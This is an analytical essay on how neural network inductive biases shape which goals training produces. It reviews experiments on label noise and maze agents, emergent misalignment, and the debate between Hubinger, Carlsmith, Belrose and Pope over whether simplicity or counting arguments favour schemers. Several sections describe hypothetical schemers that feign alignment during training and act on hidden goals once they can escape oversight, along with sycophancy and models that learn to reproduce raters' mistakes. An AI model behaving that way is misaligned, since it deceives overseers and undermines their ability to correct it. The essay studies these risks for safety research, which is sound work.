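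A second set-up had the opposite result. Marty and colleagues made 15% of the labels disagree with the digit, which limited the digit rule to 85% accuracy. They also split the images into two equal groups with opposite colour codes, so colour alone did not predict the label. A column of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of 50 patterns specific to its group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the group and then infer the label from the colour. With moderate amounts of data the networks relied on the digit, but with more data they switched to the patterns and colour. By the same reasoning, if developers' feedback contains a consistent error, a complicated rule that reproduces the error could eventually displace a simpler rule that matches their intention.

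Across different noise levels and numbers of patterns, the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. That is a strong result for a theory of this kind, though it comes from small networks on one artificial task. The networks also switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a jump.

### Agents with two goals that fit

More data may never determine which goal an agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every situation that training covers. It proves that training in such an environment may lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong objective in new situations. The proof doesn't show which objective the agent will acquire.

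In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that learned to reach an object in a maze. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross could be pursuing red things, crosses or some mixture. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, and another 96 on one object and then a second. They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, running each of 276 pairs 100 times. A single score for each object correctly predicted an agent's preference in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even though training had never offered them a choice.

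For the maze agents, shape usually counted for more than colour, whereas in the experiment by Marty and colleagues, colour was the easier feature. The results are compatible, because telling a cross from a ring is easier than sorting handwritten digits, and the maze agents used convolutional networks, which earlier research had found to favour shape. But they show that the words "red" and "cross" are a poor guide to which goal is simpler for a given network.

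The order of training also mattered. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each stage of training adds only as much value as the new target still lacks. Suppose an object needs a total value of 2 before the agent reliably pursues it, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the next target is a red ring, red already supplies 1, and red and ring share the missing 1 equally. Red ends at 1.5, cross at 1 and ring at 0.5. If the order is reversed, ring ends at 1 and cross at 0.5.

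A Bayesian would reach the same posterior from the same evidence in either order, so the Occam factor can't capture this path dependence. The effect was fairly small, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the individual patterns.

### Narrow and general misalignment

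Emergent misalignment is the closest case in language models to a direct comparison between two dispositions that fit the same training data. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated settings. A dataset of bad medical advice, for example, fits both a narrow disposition (give bad medical advice) and a general one (be harmful).

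Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), which extends work they began in 2025. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general disposition. They had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects to obtain the narrow one. The general solution was more efficient, meaning it reached a lower training loss for a parameter change of a given size. It was also more stable, because random disturbances raised its loss less.

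Both measures resemble parts of the Occam factor. A solution that tolerates disturbance fills a larger volume of parameter space, and a solution that needs only a small change has a higher density under a bell-shaped prior centred on the original model. These results are therefore the best evidence so far that something like the Occam factor affects a model's general behaviour. They don't show that "be harmful" is the shorter instruction in any language other than the model's own parameters.

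*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers some indirect support. It tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one kind of data, and no run combined better broad alignment with an equal or lower training loss. An advantage in efficiency would produce that pattern, but so would other mechanisms. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose one that involves no comparison of complexity. Models store features in overlapping directions, so strengthening the feature that fine-tuning targets also strengthens harmful features close to it.

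Emergent misalignment may be less robust than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it brittle, and suggests that it may partly reflect the choice of data and evaluation. The paper also found little evidence of a stable internal signature, because the model's representations oscillated during training whether its behaviour was getting better or worse. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the prompts in the standard test substantially changed the measured misalignment. If the amount of general misalignment depends on prompt length, a comparison between a "narrow" and a "general" solution has to hold such details fixed.

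### Can a simple fit correct bad feedback?

Some developers hope that if the mistakes in human feedback are messy and the intended behaviour is simple, a model will learn the behaviour and ignore the mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, conjecture that this happens in pretrained models, which already have concepts related to good conduct. In support they cite a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors. But they expect the model to learn systematic errors, because a simple bad habit that fits those errors can greatly lower the training loss. Their example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

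Their own experiments test a remedy in which they tell the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, and afterwards tell it that the evaluator is excellent. The control runs, which omit this label, are more relevant to the conjecture. In one, they fine-tuned a model on political articles, some with a progressive slant and some with a conservative one. Its score for even-handedness fell from 82% to about 50%, so training did not average the two slants into balance. With the label, the score fell to 65%.

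In the other, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing. If those amounts were evenly spread, a model without the label would earn the same on average by always agreeing as by telling the truth. The model started out sycophantic and training barely changed that, with a false-positive rate of 47.4% before and 47.9% after. The label cut the rate to 21.6% on average, although three of the nine runs remained sycophantic. When the reward did not separate the two rules, the model kept the one it started with, so any advantage truthfulness had from being simpler was too weak to show.

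### Giving "simple" a meaning of its own

No experiment could contradict the claim that training favours simplicity if "simple" is defined by how often training produces an outcome. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that one can interpret any prior as a preference for simplicity, because some code always gives an outcome of probability p a description of about log₂(1/p) bits. If training produces goal A eight times as often as goal B, then A is 3 bits simpler in that code, and saying that training produces A more often because A is simpler would only restate the frequencies.

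*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes a related complaint about explanations of why networks generalise. A theorem in classical learning theory shows that if a class of models has a limited capacity to fit arbitrary data, its models' error on the training data is a reliable guide to their error on new data. The theorem covers a small class of individually complicated models, but not the curves sin(αx), which have unlimited capacity despite having only one parameter. Newer explanations claim that networks pick simple individual models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to generalisation. They think that calling it "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

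A forecast about goals doesn't need such a theorem. It requires that training prefer simple goals, whether or not these generalise as developers would like, and that the forecaster be able to tell which of two goals is simpler before training has chosen between them. The hope that a simple fit will correct bad feedback also requires the intended goal to be the simple one.

The 2019 experiment on random networks meets this requirement, because a compression algorithm can score a string of 128 bits without any information about neural networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses another independent standard. Its tasks are to determine whether an odd number of k particular input bits are 1, and mathematicians have proved how hard this is for a broad family of learning methods. The paper also mentions networks designed with unusual activation functions that make them favour complex functions.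 Such networks could not exist if "simple" meant whatever training prefers, so the claim that ordinary networks favour simplicity is not true merely by definition.

Marty and colleagues' measure of simplicity is only partly independent. They estimated a feature's description length by training the same kind of network on that feature alone and adding up its excess loss before it converged, so features counted as simple if the network learned them quickly. Their prediction could still have failed, because they measured each feature separately and then tested what happened when the features competed. Soligo, Turner and colleagues measured efficiency and stability in solutions they had already trained, so these measurements could not have predicted the outcome, though they may explain it.

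A measure of simplicity for goals also has to account for what the model already knows. Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces something given all the information already available. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who owns a copy needs only the title to find it. Similarly, a goal that would take a long program to define from scratch may take only a short one given a pretrained model that already has a concept of it. They prove that only a predictor that already contains extra information about the data can do much better than a version of Solomonoff's predictor built on this measure. But they regard the evidence that real networks approximate this ideal as preliminary.

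A workable substitute would be to count how many examples a particular pretrained model needs to learn each goal when the data fit only that goal. Researchers would record the ranking, train fresh copies of the model on data that fit both goals, and see which goal the copies adopt. A pair of goals would be informative only if the model did not already tend to act on the one it learns faster, since otherwise habit could explain the result as well as simplicity. Brown and Young came closest to such a test when they used agents trained on one object to predict the preferences of agents trained on two. But they estimated the strength of each feature from the agents' own choices, so their model predicts goals without showing that training favours simpler ones.

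## Judging the argument that simplicity favours deceptive goals

Without such a test, the case that training favours schemers rests on argument. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) gives a detailed version that appeals to simplicity.

He supposes that developers train a model on situations so varied and difficult that it can do well only by fully understanding what the developers want. Three kinds of model would then behave perfectly throughout training. The first has the intended goal. The second wants to find out what the developers want and do it. The third, a schemer, has a different goal and behaves well so that it can pursue that goal later. All three behave identically in training, so only inductive bias can determine which one training produces.

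Hubinger then assumes low path dependence, meaning that similar training runs end at essentially the same solution whatever happens along the way. He leaned towards this view only slightly, and did so partly because of evidence from Mingard and colleagues that SGD resembles random sampling. He made a separate case for expecting schemers under high path dependence, but that case depends on the order in which a model learns things, not on simplicity.

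If the route doesn't matter, we can compare the finished models. Hubinger divides each into three parts:

complexity of the model = world model + optimisation procedure + goal

A model's world model is its information about how things work, and its optimisation procedure is its method of finding plans. Every model that does well needs roughly the same two, so only the goal makes one model simpler than another. A model with the intended goal has to contain a full description of it. A model that defers to the developers needs a reliable way to identify what they want. A schemer can have whichever long-term goal is shortest to describe, such as making paperclips. That description doesn't get longer when the intended goal gets more complicated, so Hubinger expects simplicity to favour the schemer once the intended goal is complicated enough.

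### Is a schemer simpler overall?

Unlike an honest model, a schemer must work out that good behaviour serves its goal and judge when it can safely stop. Hubinger treats this as extra running time, not extra complexity, because a capable planner with a long-term goal could work out the strategy afresh each time instead of storing it in its parameters. He accepts that a preference for fast computation would disfavour schemers, but expects developers to move away from it. His evidence is that translation models just large enough to fit their training data had the worst error on new data. This is weak support because the experiments varied network size, which limits both how much a network can store and how much it can compute.

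In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith doubts that the three parts separate so cleanly. If a network's goals are spread through many overlapping habits, the strategic reasoning may need its own parameters. He later wrote that this extra reasoning seemed more important than the schemer's simpler goal.

Hubinger's calculation also overstates the complexity of the model with the intended goal. A schemer has to understand that goal in detail to imitate a model that has it, so its world model already contains the description. An honest model with the same world model needs only a pointer to that description (in effect, "pursue that") rather than a second copy, just as the schemer needs a pointer to paperclips. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and others accepted in 2023 that the relevant complexity is whatever a goal adds to a good world model. Ebtekar and colleagues'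 notion of accessibility leads to the same correction.

### Fifty parameters in a trillion

A schemer may still have some advantage, because a wider range of goals would motivate scheming. Carlsmith imagines the world model as a numbered database of concepts, ordered from easiest to hardest to point at. If the intended goal is at position 12,634 and a goal that would motivate scheming is at position 100, the pointer to the schemer's goal is about 7 bits shorter.

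To see how large the saving could get, Carlsmith supposes that the database holds 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a thousand trillion, any of which could become a goal. Giving each concept its own 50-bit string would be enough to tell them apart, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, and the intended goal has a code of about average length, pointing at it takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest goal. That is one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

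Carlsmith takes this as a sign that the simplicity differences are very small. But under a simplicity prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a 50-bit difference favours the simpler goal by odds of 2⁵⁰ to one, or about a thousand trillion to one. So the difference could be negligible or decisive, depending on how strongly training favours simplicity.

Carlsmith is most convinced by the idea that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other uses, which raises the model's reward. If simplicity helps in this way, a difference of 50 parameters in a trillion would hardly matter. It could matter a great deal if SGD picks solutions roughly in proportion to the parameter space they fill, as the experiments on small networks suggest. Even then, we would need evidence that each extra bit in a pointer halves that space, because the database is only an illustration.

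Fifty bits is also very little information, just over six bytes, or enough for six letters of plain text. If a schemer's strategic reasoning took 60 bits to specify, it would exceed the largest possible saving by 10 bits, leaving odds of about a thousand to one against the schemer. So the argument depends heavily on Hubinger's claim that this reasoning adds almost nothing to the parameters.

Hubinger described developers as "some number of bits underwater" but didn't claim to know the number. He thought a 10-bit disadvantage might be easy to overcome, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. If Carlsmith's ceiling is even roughly right, the disadvantage from simpler goals alone is much closer to 10 bits.

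The argument also implies odd goals for schemers. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed knowledge of physics. If training selects strongly for simplicity and the route training takes doesn't matter, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and most stories about schemers give them goals closer to their training, such as acquiring gold for ever. One could reply that training makes the concepts it uses often easier to point at, but this would also help the honest models, because training uses the intended goal and the reward more than almost anything else.

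Carlsmith also questions whether Occam's razor applies to goals. A preference for simple hypotheses may help a network predict the world because the world has simple patterns. But unless there are objective moral truths, there is no correct goal for a simple one to match, so this explanation of why training favours simplicity doesn't apply to goals.

### Would the same counting predict overfitting?

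Hubinger also made a counting argument. Very few possible models have exactly the intended goal, but almost any long-term goal could lead a model to scheme, so there are many more possible schemers. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, meaning they memorise their training examples and fail on new ones.

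Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Almost every function that gets the 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, so counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but it generalised. Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to do so doesn't explain the result. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data.

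Belrose and Pope trace the argument's flaw to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and Belrose and Pope see no reason to think that SGD follows any particular division.

In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger argued that it should have counted programs, not functions. Imagine a computer that reads an endless string of random bits as its program. A program n bits long runs on a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all strings, because the bits after it make no difference. Suppose the rule for addition takes 100 bits, while a memorising program takes 200 bits before its table of arbitrary answers begins. However many tables are possible, together they share only 2⁻²⁰⁰ of the strings, compared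 with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for addition, so by this count a trained network should generalise.

The same count can still favour schemers. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify, "have some long-term goal" takes 20, and choosing a particular long-term goal takes another 15. Each schemer then takes 35 bits and is 32 times less likely than the model with the intended goal. But there are 2¹⁵ schemers, so together they are 1,024 times more likely than that model. Hubinger's conclusion therefore doesn't require any single schemer to be simpler than the model with the intended goal. But Carlsmith's ceiling still applies. If the pointer to the intended goal takes 50 bits, all the other pointers together can be at most 2⁵⁰ times as probable.

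One of the essay's authors replied that deep learning doesn't meaningfully resemble this idealised computer. Hubinger agreed that real inductive biases aren't purely about simplicity, but he thought simplicity was a reasonable first approximation because networks don't generally overfit.

Hubinger is right that counting functions was a mistake. The experiments with random parameter settings suggest instead counting the settings of an actual network that produce each kind of model. The parameters that choose a schemer's long-term goal could vary widely without changing its behaviour in training, which would increase the number of settings that produce a schemer, but the parameters behind its strategic reasoning would have little room to vary, because an error there would spoil its performance. Which kind of model has more settings depends on how many parameters are in each group, and neither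 side offers an estimate.

Carlsmith defends a weaker version of the counting argument. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know Bob's tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he once chose golf in a city with many more cinemas than golf courses shouldn't much change our view. Similarly, SGD's tendency to avoid overfitting is evidence against schemers only if schemers lack whatever feature makes SGD favour networks that generalise. The obvious candidate is simplicity, which leads back to the dispute over whether simplicity favours schemers.

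Belrose and Pope also offer more specific objections. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. They also think a schemer's chains of reasoning would be hard to implement, because deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. These objections are better than the comparison with overfitting because they concern how networks learn. But Carlsmith points out that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after it stops pretending, so whether the change counts as abrupt depends partly on whether we describe the schemer by its behaviour or by its goal.

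The experiment that Hubinger cited in reply does not settle the question. His team trained models to behave deceptively, and further training removed the behaviour from small models but not large ones. He first said this result disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. After a commenter objected that the deception hadn't arisen by itself, he agreed that the results were evidence but not definitive.

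### Learning the rater instead of the goal

A model can also acquire a wrong goal without deceiving anyone, because the wrong goal may fit the training data better than the intended one. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes an AI that should learn to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects there, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The developers want the AI to learn "strawberry", but the training data record button presses. A convincing plastic strawberry would also lead to a press, as would a small robot that ran over and pushed the button.

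If the person at the button mistakenly labels a scarf as a strawberry, no fact about strawberries will explain the label. A concept closer to the button can explain it, so a sufficiently capable learner will find that it fits the data better. Letting the AI test its hypotheses may make things worse, because if it pushes the button itself, the result confirms that button presses are what count.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) generalises the point in item 20 of his "List of Lethalities", which sets out reasons to expect advanced AI to be catastrophic. He says human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings is a model of the raters that includes their mistakes.

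An invented example shows how quickly this could matter. Suppose raters label answers good or bad and make a predictable mistake on 1 label in 1,000. A learner that has only the intended goal must treat the mistakes as random noise. Its average cost per label is

0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0114 bits

A learner that models the rater predicts every label, so it needs no bits to correct its predictions. If its rule takes 100 extra bits to describe, it catches up after 100/0.0114, or about 8,800 labels, by which time the raters have made only about nine mistakes.

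More careful raters would delay the switch. At one mistake in 10,000 labels, it would come after about 68,000 labels. A model that had already learned how people think would switch sooner, because it might need only 10 extra bits, and about 880 labels would be enough at the original error rate. This is why Arbital warns that the problem may first appear when an AI becomes capable enough to model human psychology. If the mistakes were truly random, modelling the rater wouldn't help predict them and would give no advantage.

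Training labels can't distinguish a schemer from an honest model. But when the labels contain predictable mistakes, each one counts against the intended goal, and enough of them will outweigh any fixed simplicity advantage that goal has.

But the calculation applies most directly to a reward model, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use to train an assistant. A network can predict ratings without having high ratings as its goal. Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful AI that learned to maximise ratings perfectly would kill the people who give them. Belrose and Pope doubt that optimising an internal score leads to such plans. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that, given enough plans, the system would tell staff to clean the operating room constantly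 and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital, because nothing in the classifier's training would give blackmail an extreme score. The system would still be useless, so the example is a better argument against catastrophe than against an AI learning the wrong goal.

### When a shortcut wins

The opposite mistake is to learn something too simple. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn that this could happen even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. They imagine that developers write thousands of pages of instructions, and that only one way of behaving satisfies them all. A shortcut that follows most of the instructions may be much simpler.

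Their argument uses the switch between solutions that singular learning theory predicts as data grow. The shortcut has the higher posterior probability as long as

n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss per example)

As evidence that SGD can behave similarly, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later settled on a more complex one. They also warn that compressing a finished model to run on a phone trades some accuracy for simplicity, which could favour shortcuts again.

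Both mistakes can threaten the same training run. Add to the rater example a shortcut that takes 200 bits fewer than the intended goal but gets 5% of the labels wrong, which costs it about 0.286 bits per label. Counting the shortcut's own description as zero, the total costs in bits are:

| Labels | Shortcut | Intended goal | Model of the rater | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 201 | 300 | shortcut |
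| 2,000 | 573 | 223 | 300 | intended goal |
| 20,000 | 5,728 | 428 | 300 | model of the rater |

The intended goal needs the fewest bits only between about 730 and 8,800 labels. More data first favours it over the shortcut, then starts to favour reproducing the rater's mistakes. Marty and colleagues saw a similar late switch when their digit-reading networks began to exploit patterns in the wrong labels. If modelling the rater took fewer extra bits, this range could disappear. At 10 extra bits, it would shrink to between about 730 and 880 labels.

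Some people find a bias towards simple functions reassuring in today's language models. Developers train these models mostly on human writing and then limit how far later training can move them, so the simplest function that fits the data may stay close to ordinary human behaviour. Those who expect misalignment reply that nobody can see every regularity in the data, so nobody knows what that function will do in new situations. The bias weakens the claim that training could produce any of countless goals with equal ease, but the goal it favours may still not be the one developers intended. The reassurance also weakens as developers rely more on rewards and AI-generated data, because the simplest fit then depends less on human writing and more on whatever the rewards measure.
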